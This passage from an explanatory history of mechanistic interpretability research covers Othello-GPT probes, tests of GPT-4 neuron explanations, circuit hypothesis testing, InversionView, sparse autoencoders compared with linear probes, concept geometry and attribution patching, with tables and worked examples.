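For the workshop paper, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The table compares the accuracy of these probes with that of probes for the original labels.

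| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

A linear probe trained on the new labels was more accurate than a non-linear probe trained on the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported nearly identical accuracies for the new labels, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and found that the linear probe also worked on a one-layer version of the model.

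The 90.9% for layer 0 is probably in the wrong column. In a separate test before the first layer, the linear probe was only 76.8% accurate at classifying squares as empty or occupied, and its accuracy on all three labels can't be higher than that. The whole row seems to be shifted one layer to the left. Moving it back doesn't affect the conclusion, because the new labels still give the highest accuracy in every layer.

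One of the baselines also looks wrong. Nanda and colleagues reported an accuracy of 34% to 37% for a linear probe on an untrained network, but always answering "empty" would be right about half the time. Guessing each square's most common contents at that point in the game was a more useful baseline, with an accuracy of 61.8%.

### Why the labels mattered

Suppose that, for one occupied square, the model stores two numbers. h₁ is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. h₂ is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when h₁ and h₂ have the same sign and white when they have different signs. A linear probe failed on this same pattern in the toy network.

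If all four combinations are equally common, the linear probe with the lowest loss ignores both numbers and gives black and white a probability of ½ each. The labels "mine" and "yours" depend only on h₁, so a linear probe can predict them perfectly. Nanda's first probe worked for a similar reason, since h₂ is always +1 when black is to move.

This would also explain why the original linear probes reached only about 75% accuracy. According to Li and colleagues, always guessing "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore be right about 76% of the time.

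Nanda suspected that the non-linear probes had read the equivalents of h₁ and h₂ and combined them. If so, the probe performed the non-linear step, the kind of problem Hewitt and Liang had warned about in 2019. The comparison with an untrained network could not reveal this, because an untrained network does not compute who owns each disc, so the probe has nothing to combine. Measuring mutual information wouldn't have helped either, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so both contain the same information about the board.

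The researchers had disagreed about what the probe results meant. Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", had predicted an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected a truly non-linear one.

Nanda and colleagues took the result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They added that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which quantity the researcher has in mind. A neuron that stores the square of a distance represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance.

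### Changing the board by adding a vector

To test whether the model used the new representation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

h′ = h + αw

Here w is the probe's direction for the label they wanted a square to have, and α sets the size of the change. For example, they added the "mine" direction for a square to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the "empty" direction to remove a disc. The table shows the average number of errors over 1,000 cases.

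| Change to one square | No intervention | Gradient steps, non-linear probe | Adding a linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The lists of predicted and legal moves have the same length, so for every illegal move the model predicts, it misses a legal one. Errors therefore come in pairs, and an average of 0.10 errors per case means that at least 95% of cases had none.

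Nanda and colleagues didn't compare their directions with random ones. That omission matters less here than in the 2018 experiment, where the correct answer was one of two verb forms. Changing the activations in a random direction could easily disrupt the model's predictions, but it would be unlikely to produce the full list of legal moves on a particular new board. The intervention required changes at several layers, perhaps because later layers could still use information from earlier, unchanged ones.

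The gradient steps had worked almost as well, even though they relied on a probe for black and white. So a successful intervention is good evidence that the model uses some information, but it doesn't show that the researcher has correctly described how the model represents it.

The linear description was more useful for finding out how the model computed the board. Each part of a Transformer adds its output to the activation. If those outputs are c₁, c₂ and so on, then for any direction w,

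w · h = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + …

A researcher can therefore measure how much each part contributes to a label such as "empty". Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer passed on which squares players had already used. The vectors carrying this information had an average cosine similarity of −0.86 with the probe's "empty" direction, where −1 means exactly opposite. After these heads, the probe correctly classified squares as empty or occupied 98.9% of the time. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits the new labels.

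The model's board representation did not explain all of its behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the right legal moves before the layer where the probes could first read the whole board. This became more common towards the end, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule might be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model had several circuits for the same task.

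Othello-GPT is also an unusually favourable case, because its only task has exact rules and the board contains all the information the task requires. Nanda called any extension to ordinary language models speculative. Researchers were still debating the evidence even for Othello two years later, when *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with other language models and methods meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier studies.

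### Testing written explanations of neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), another paper at the 2023 workshop, had a much less encouraging result. It tested explanations from Steven Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A typical explanation was a phrase such as "days of the week". The paper tested whether the explanations correctly described when the neurons were active, and then whether the neurons affected the model's output as the explanations implied.

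The first test used a random sample of 300 explanations from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scores. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the words and phrases that matched its explanation (precision), and 50% of the words and phrases that activated it matched the explanation (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, was inactive for "Thursday" in one sentence but active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

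GPT-4's scores could miss such errors because they came from only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If a fraction q of all passages contain it, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − q)⁵.

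If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between GPT-4's scores and their own F1 scores. All 300 explanations had high GPT-4 scores, so this correlation is weaker evidence against those scores than it seems.

They then trained linear probes on groups of neurons. The average F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar explanations, but it was 0.69 with 16 random neurons. The random neurons likely did almost as well because information about a concept is spread over many neurons, so a probe can find it almost anywhere.

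For the second test, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which Atticus Geiger had helped to develop. To test the explanation "years" for a neuron, for example, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer "2001".

They used several tasks of this kind, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by GPT-4's confidence in the relevant explanation and swapped the values of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They compared this with swapping random neurons and the neurons whose activity best matched the concept in the test sentences.

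On most tasks, the neurons chosen with GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen for numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by their activity on the test sentences. Using the test sentences gave that method an advantage, but its success shows that the model had more influential neurons to find. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as predicted.

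They concluded that single neurons were probably the wrong unit to explain. They also doubted that ordinary language was precise enough for such explanations. More than 30% of the explanations included the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean ingredients, Italian food or both.

This paper and the one on Othello were among eight that BlackboxNLP selected for talks that year. The programme includes a slot for awards but doesn't name any winners, so it doesn't show how the judges ranked the papers.

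### Two communities

After the awards, the workshop held its hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), presented at BlackboxNLP the following year, describes the panel as an attempt to bridge a divide between two groups that were studying language models in similar ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe had long belonged to the older group, the NLP interpretability researchers around the workshop.

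Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the origins of mechanistic interpretability to computer vision. Olah introduced the term in 2020, when most interpretability research on images produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's decision. Many researchers had begun to doubt these maps, and he wanted a name to distinguish the study of circuits from this work. He and his colleagues moved on to language models in 2021, but the community that formed around their research had few links to the researchers already studying such models.

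Many members of the mechanistic interpretability community came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. They joined because they thought advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and hoped understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 the community shared most of its work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know the new community existed, and its members may have assumed NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

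Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- in the narrow technical sense, research that uses causal methods to explain how a network's internal activations lead from its input to its output;
- in the broad technical sense, any research on a network's internals, including its activations and weights;
- in the narrow cultural sense, any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
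- in the broad cultural sense, all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A plain probe is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one. The 2018 study of number in an LSTM meets the narrow technical definition because it included an intervention, but not the narrow cultural one, since its authors were NLP researchers. The Othello paper meets both the broad and narrow versions of the technical and cultural definitions.

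Some researchers wanted an even stricter technical definition, which would require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in mechanistic interpretability. One example is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", they locate each earlier "A" and the "B" that followed it. The discovery doesn't explain how the model recognises the pattern, or how it turns what the heads have found into a prediction.

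### Was probing being reinvented?

In 2023, the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe collected this and similar complaints. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's organisers, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, including better baselines. Others said particular findings were "not new" or already published.

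Social media posts are weak evidence about a field, but Saphra and Wiegreffe also give specific examples. Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, as had Geiger and colleagues, separately, at BlackboxNLP. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so they omitted the debate over control tasks. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders then raised the same questions about causation that NLP researchers had discussed for earlier probes.

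In their Othello study, Li and colleagues did not cite Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 study, although the two studies used similar interventions. Nanda and colleagues did cite it in their own Othello study, along with Pimentel's work and other research on the limits of probes.

Nanda's blog post is also the best evidence of what the new community added. He was wary of probes in general and didn't claim to have invented them. He asked whether the probe or the model was doing the computation, whether the model used the feature, and whether the probe had found the feature itself or something computed from it later. BlackboxNLP researchers had been asking much the same questions since 2018. Nanda was pleasantly surprised by the results and headed one of his conclusions "Probing is surprisingly legit".

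For Nanda, the new parts were how he found the labels and how he planned to use the probe. He found the right labels by examining neurons, guided by a general theory of how networks represent features. Control tasks and description length can show how easily a probe learns a given set of labels, but researchers have to come up with the labels first. He then wanted to use the probe in the middle of the network so that researchers could study how earlier layers compute the board separately from how later layers use it to choose moves. Most research on circuits in language models had traced a behaviour from input to output.

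Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that some of the work was new. They describe Olah's approach as a major advance in computer vision, and say that research on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of attention by explaining how pairs of heads work together. They object mainly to the idea that the new community had a different method for studying language models. In his guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition of the field and wrote that it "feels distinct" because of its culture and taste in research.

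They also credit the newcomers with much of the field's recent popularity and funding. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and many NLP researchers had started to use the term for their own work. But the two groups still published in different places. At the 2023 panel, Nanda conceded that his community was becoming more involved with academic conferences, but not with specialised NLP venues. Its members preferred machine learning conferences, and by 2024 they had started their own workshops there.

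## 2024: the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML

The mechanistic interpretability community held its first academic workshop at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The workshop accepted 93 papers and gave prizes to five. Its page doesn't give the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated from it.

People from both groups that had met at BlackboxNLP in 2023 took part. Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda were among the seven organisers, and Naomi Saphra was on the panel. Chris Olah gave one of the three invited talks remotely.

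### The call for papers

The organisers invited papers on new techniques, network components, superposition, applications, automation, and basic questions such as whether circuits and features are the right way to think about models. They also welcomed software, tutorials, position papers and rigorous negative results.

By 2024, linear probes were a standard baseline against which researchers had to justify newer methods. In the call for papers, the organisers asked where mechanistic interpretability was useful "in a fair comparison with e.g. linear probing or finetuning baselines". (Fine-tuning means training a model further, usually on examples of the desired behaviour.) They acknowledged the criticism that the field concentrated on cherry-picked toy tasks, and hoped for cases in which its methods beat strong alternatives.

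The organisers wrote that good techniques would "ideally involve causally intervening on the model", so they preferred interventions but did not require them for acceptance. They also asked about the weaknesses of activation patching and similar methods. They warned of "interpretability illusions", explanations that seem right but are spurious, and asked whether popular techniques produced illusions that nobody had noticed.

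First prize went to a paper on the geometry of concepts, second prize to a paper on a method for reading activations, and third prize to a paper on statistical tests for circuits. Two papers received honourable mentions, one on the limits of causal interventions and one comparing SAEs with linear probes.

### Testing published circuits

By 2024, researchers had published circuits for a range of small tasks, but it was hard to judge how good these circuits were. Kevin Wang and colleagues, for example, had reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 for a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, with no reference point to show whether that was impressive. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests that could provide one. They applied them to six circuits from earlier research:

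- indirect object identification (IOI), the circuit found by Wang and colleagues, with which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary";
- greater-than, with which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
- induction, with which a two-layer Transformer continues a repeated pattern, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley";
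- docstring, with which a four-layer Transformer predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function;
- two circuits in Transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so the researchers knew the right circuit in advance.

Shi and colleagues treated attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the other main part of each Transformer layer) as nodes, and the connections between them as edges. To run a circuit on its own, they replaced the values on all edges outside it. For IOI, greater-than and docstring, they took the replacements from a run on a similar input that lacked the key information. In the example about the war, they changed 1973 to 1901, so almost any year would be a valid answer. For induction, they used zeros. To knock out a circuit, they replaced the values on the edges inside it.

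They first tested three properties that an ideal circuit should have. One was equivalence, meaning that the circuit does the task as well as the full model. Let Δ(x) be the circuit's score on input x minus the model's score. The null hypothesis was

|P(Δ(x) > 0) − ½| < 0.1,

so the circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

Another test was for independence. If the circuit is solely responsible for a task, the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the task without it. The null hypothesis was that the model's scores with the circuit knocked out were statistically independent of its usual scores. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence would appear by chance.

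The last was minimality, meaning that every edge matters. For each edge e, they measured the average change in the circuit's score after removing it:

δ(e) = E|s(C) − s(C without e)|.

To find out how large this change would be for a useless edge, they repeatedly added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges, assuming that the path had contributed nothing. The null hypothesis for each edge in the original circuit was that removing it changed the score more than removing at least 90% of these useless edges. If they could reject this for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, the circuit was not minimal.

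| Circuit | How often it beat the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Same scores by design | Pass | Pass (p = 1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |

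It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The paper's main text says it is, but an appendix reports that only the induction and compiled circuits passed the minimality test, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges mattered significantly more than useless ones.

Failing the equivalence test is weaker evidence against a circuit than it may seem, because the test counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that did slightly worse on every input would fail. Even a perfect copy of the model would fail if the formula were applied literally, since it would never beat the model. Shi and colleagues therefore couldn't run this test on the compiled circuits and counted them as passing by design.

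The induction circuit's pass on the independence test also calls for some caution. A circuit passes when the test finds no dependence, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss a real dependence. The induction data contained only 40 passages of text.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

Shi and colleagues then used easier tests based on random circuits. These had much the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it had to beat at least 96 of them.

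The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits containing 30%. These results are good evidence that the published circuits contain important parts of the model, but beating a large random circuit is easier than it sounds. If a task needs 40 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it will keep all 40 only about 1.5% of the time.

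Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than knocking out random edges from the rest of the model. But for IOI and greater-than, knocking out the circuit also did more damage than knocking out the entire model, though only when the knocked-out activations were replaced with activations from another input. Replacing every activation runs the model on the other input, while replacing some of them mixes activations from two inputs, which may disrupt the model more. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from a knock-out isn't enough to judge a circuit.

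Finally, Shi and colleagues removed edges from the circuits, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit was just as faithful with about half of its edges gone, and the IOI circuit with about 20% gone. The researchers concluded that the published circuits were far from random but did not fully match the ideal. They also warned that a circuit's results could change with the experimental setup, such as the choice of replacement values.

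### Causes that interventions can miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that the usual interventions could miss some causes altogether. Suppose that two neurons, A₁ and A₂, both activate a third:

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂).

If A₁ and A₂ are both 1, switching off either one leaves B at 1, the same problem as with three copies of the tense in the toy network. But if both neurons start at 0, switching one on raises B to 1, which reveals that neuron's effect. Mueller therefore recommended that researchers activate inactive components as well as deactivate active ones.

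Researchers had already found a related problem in language models, where a backup attention head takes over only after another head stops working. But Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that large language models contain groups of components that are all fully redundant at once. The effects of several components usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference.

His other concern was that the first step in a chain of causes doesn't always cause the last. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards her, and she survives because she ducked, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one neuron can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, even though the first has little effect on the output. A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output may therefore leave out earlier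 components that affected them.

Mueller gave an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing that activated it. He looked for components that affected this feature rather than the output. He found some that detected particular numbers. These fed into components that detected lists of numbers, which fed into components that detected increasing sequences.

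### Reading an activation without choosing labels

A circuit can show where information travels without showing what the information is, and a probe needs labels in advance. Nanda had found the labels for Othello-GPT by studying individual neurons. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), which won second prize, proposed a more general method.

They started from the idea that an activation's information is whatever the inputs that produce it have in common. Different inputs to a real network rarely produce exactly the same activation, so they looked for inputs that produced nearly the same one. Let f(x) be the activation for input x, and z the activation they wanted to understand. They defined its ε-preimage as

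B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where D measures the distance between two activations and ε is a threshold. In two of their studies, D was the ordinary distance between the activations divided by the length of z, and ε was 0.1.

In the toy network from the first section, every past-tense sentence with a plural subject produces the activation (+1, +1). These sentences share both tense and number, so the activation contains both. If a later layer kept only h₂, the preimage would also include past-tense sentences with singular subjects. A researcher reading these examples could see that the network had kept tense and dropped number.

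A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so Huang, Panwar and colleagues trained a second network, the decoder, to take an activation z and generate inputs that might have produced it. They then ran each generated input through the original network to check that its activation was close to z. This check catches inputs that don't belong in the preimage, but not inputs that the decoder failed to generate. If the decoder missed a whole group of inputs, the activation would seem to contain more information than it does. They checked for this by listing possible inputs in one of their studies and by writing counterexamples.

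The simplest study used a two-layer Transformer trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the correct answer was "8", the number of times "v" appears before the bar. The model was right 99.53% of the time. In one input, the letter to count was "g", which appeared three times. Just before the first layer's feed-forward block, the inputs with the closest activations all had "g" as the letter to count, but it appeared three times in some and four times in others. After the block, only inputs with a count of three were within the distance threshold. In the next layer, the activation at the colon still contained the count, but the inputs within the threshold had different letters to count. The network had largely dropped the letter's identity, which it no longer needed.

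Huang, Panwar and colleagues then tested whether the network used this path by patching in activations from an input that differed by one letter. Patching the first layer's attention head at the letter to be counted produced the entire change in the answer, and also patching the second layer's head at the colon made no further difference. When they patched the second layer's head first, that alone produced the entire change. This fits a single path from the first head to the second.

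They also applied InversionView to the 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had needed several specially designed datasets to work out what some of these heads did. With InversionView, the researchers could work out most of this from the generated examples. Their interpretation differed from that of Wang and colleagues for only three heads, which had also been difficult to interpret with the earlier methods.

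### How this differs from a probe

A third study, on adding three-digit numbers, best illustrates what this method can show that a probe might miss. For most numbers, the network represented the two digits in a column separately. But when the digits in the tens column added up to 9, it sometimes represented only their sum, so 7 + 2 and 4 + 5 produced nearly the same activation. A probe trained to predict the sum could succeed in both cases, because it could add the separate digits itself. A researcher using probes would have to think of testing for the difference.

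When the tens column sums to 9, a carry from the ones column also changes the hundreds column. In 347 + 255, the ones column carries 1, which turns the 9 in the tens column into 10 and makes the first digit of the answer 6 instead of 5. The network did not consistently include this carry when it predicted the first digit. Huang, Panwar and colleagues found that this explained all of its mistakes on that digit, so they had identified a specific flaw in its algorithm as well as the information it used.

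The method still depends on the researcher's judgement. Someone has to notice what the examples have in common, and Huang, Panwar and colleagues adjusted ε until they could see coherent concepts in them. A threshold chosen this way could make an activation look tidier than it is.

The threshold can also hide information that the network uses. In the counting example, inputs with three and four letters looked almost equally close before the feed-forward block. But this block reads only the activation at its own position, so that activation must already have encoded the difference between three and four. A probe trained on the count might have detected it. The two methods could therefore work well together, with InversionView used to find candidate labels and a probe used to measure how reliably the activations encode them.

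Huang, Panwar and colleagues also tried InversionView on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, but studied only some of its attention heads and did not attempt a full explanation. They presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and used interventions to test the algorithms they proposed for counting and addition.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

SAEs don't need preset labels either, but researchers rarely know what a good set of features should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues avoided this problem in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) by using board games, where they could list many of the features in advance. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, Othello-GPT and a similar chess model. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time.

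They scored the SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each possible fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", and averaged these features' F1 scores. For reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find features that were right at least 95% of the time when they indicated a particular fact, then used these features to rebuild the boards in 1,000 other games and scored the results by F1. They used only activations from just before white's moves, because the SAE features, like Nanda's probes, typically distinguished "mine" from "yours" rather than white from black.

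| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random model's low scores show that the SAEs had found something the trained models had learned. But linear probes, the older method, did better on every measure, even though the table gives the best result from all of the SAEs. The workshop's organisers had asked for a comparison close to this one.

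The comparison somewhat favored the probes, which were trained on the same facts used for scoring, while the SAEs received no labels. The SAEs' high reconstruction scores suggest that they captured much more of the board than their coverage scores imply. For example, a feature might respond to a knight on F3 only in one common arrangement of pieces. If it is always right but detects only 30% of the knights on that square, its F1 score is 0.46, even though several such features together could detect nearly all of them.

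Karvonen and colleagues also introduced a new way to train SAEs. The usual penalty on the sum of the feature strengths discourages strong features as well as unnecessary ones. They replaced it with

λ Σ f_i^p,

and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, every active feature costs about the same regardless of its strength, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active features. SAEs trained this way had coverage comparable to that of Gated SAEs, a more complex design that needs 50% more computation each time it runs.

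These results favour the probe for properties that researchers can already label. An SAE is more useful for finding properties that nobody has thought to label, but the scores can't measure this well because they depend on the researchers' list of facts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and said that a similar test would be hard to create for ordinary language.

### The first prize

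Three of the five winning papers evaluated existing methods, and the first prize went to a paper about representations. None of the five was mainly about a newly discovered circuit in a pretrained language model. The judges evidently didn't think the study of circuits had replaced the older question of how networks represent concepts, although the workshop's page doesn't give their reasons.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it turns an activation into a probability for each possible next token:

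P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and γ(y) is a vector for the token y. Earlier work had represented a contrast such as male and female as a direction, for example the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". But many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Park and colleagues showed how to represent such concepts as vectors with a definite length, which allowed comparisons between concepts at different levels of a hierarchy.

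In their talk at the workshop, Park and colleagues began with a requirement about interventions. Moving an activation along the direction for "animal" should make animals more probable as the next word, but it shouldn't change the balance between mammals and birds. They proved that, in a suitably transformed space, this leads to right angles between certain vectors. If v is the vector for each concept, then

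v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0.

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "mammal" (2, −1). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). They also concluded that the members of a category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. They reported that these predictions held in Google's Gemma model, which they tested with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

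The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* challenged this evidence. Its authors ran Park and colleagues' code on other lists of words and found right angles for joy and sadness, which they had expected to point in opposite directions. They also found both right angles and simplices for five groups of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine".

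They attributed this to the large number of dimensions in the model's activations. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 2,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. Simplices are just as easy to find. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and five random points in 2,000 dimensions almost always form a simplex.

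This argument works well for the simplices but doesn't fully explain the hierarchy. If a and b are random vectors of the same length, they are nearly at right angles, but the angle between a and b − a is about 135°. The results from the nonsense groups are therefore more persuasive than the theory. They suggest that the right angles came partly from how the code estimated the vectors, perhaps because it used the same words to estimate a category and its members. The nonsense groups are a control with meaningless labels, like the random tags that Hewitt and Liang had used for probes five years earlier.

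*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later appeared at NeurIPS. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) chose the first-prize paper for a talk in 2025, placing it in the top 1.8% of submissions, according to Choe's website. In their slides for the talk, Choe and colleagues described categories as polytopes, a broader class of shapes that includes simplices.

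Later researchers extended the work and revised its explanation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) pointed out that the original method could handle only concepts that fit in a single token. The paper also studied earlier layers and relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found a similar hierarchical structure in language models and in word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. It concluded that the hierarchy was real but did not require exact right angles, and could arise from the statistics of ordinary text.

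## 2024–2025: circuits and a shared benchmark at BlackboxNLP

BlackboxNLP met in Miami a few months after the ICML workshop, and its 2024 proceedings included a circuit-finding method that had started outside NLP. Neel Nanda described attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, in a 2023 post on his website. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to every connection in a model, and BlackboxNLP published the paper the following year. In 2025 the workshop held a competition to find circuits and causal variables, and two of the three teams that searched for circuits built on this method.

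### Attribution patching

Researchers had found the early circuits largely by hand. Arthur Conmy and others automated part of the work with a program called ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery). ACDC tests the edges in a model by activation patching and removes an edge if replacing its activation barely changes the output. Every test requires another run of the model, so the compute needed rises quickly with the number of edges.

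Let e_clean be the activation on an edge for the original input, and e_corr the activation on the same edge for a similar input that lacks the key information. Let L measure the output, for example as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Activation patching measures the change in L when e_corr replaces e_clean. Attribution patching estimates this change as

L(e_corr) − L(e_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

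where the gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes with each entry of e, measured at e_clean. This is a first-order estimate, which means that it assumes the rate stays constant all the way from e_clean to e_corr.

Attribution patching needs fewer runs because it estimates the effects of all the edges at once. One run on each input records the activations on every edge, and one backward pass, the calculation that networks use in training, gives all the gradients. For a model with 10,000 edges, activation patching takes about 10,000 runs for each pair of inputs, while attribution patching takes two runs and a backward pass. In a method they called edge attribution patching (EAP), Syed and colleagues averaged the estimates over many pairs, ranked the edges by the size of their estimated effect and kept the top ones as the circuit.

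They compared EAP with ACDC on three of the tasks that Shi and colleagues later used in their circuit tests: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and docstring. They treated the published circuits as correct and measured, at each possible cut-off, how many of the correct edges each method included and how many other edges it included by mistake. EAP did best overall on two tasks and ACDC on the third, so they concluded that EAP was at least competitive and needed much less compute.

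However, Syed and colleagues acknowledged that circuits found by people are imperfect. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, and a method that correctly left out those edges would have scored lower in this comparison. The results are good evidence that EAP recovers what slower methods had found, but weaker evidence that it finds what the model uses.

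EAP's success is also surprising because its estimates were poor. On the docstring task, a linear fit between the estimates and the effects measured by activation patching had an R² of only 0.27. The slope was 0.53, which the researchers took to mean that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. When they gradually moved the activation on one badly overestimated edge from e_clean to e_corr, its effect levelled off partway.

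For example, suppose that L(e) = 2e − e², and e goes from 0 to 1. L rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimate is twice the real change. If L(e) = e² instead, L still rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. EAP therefore can't use ACDC's recommended measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. This divergence is at its minimum before anything has changed, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

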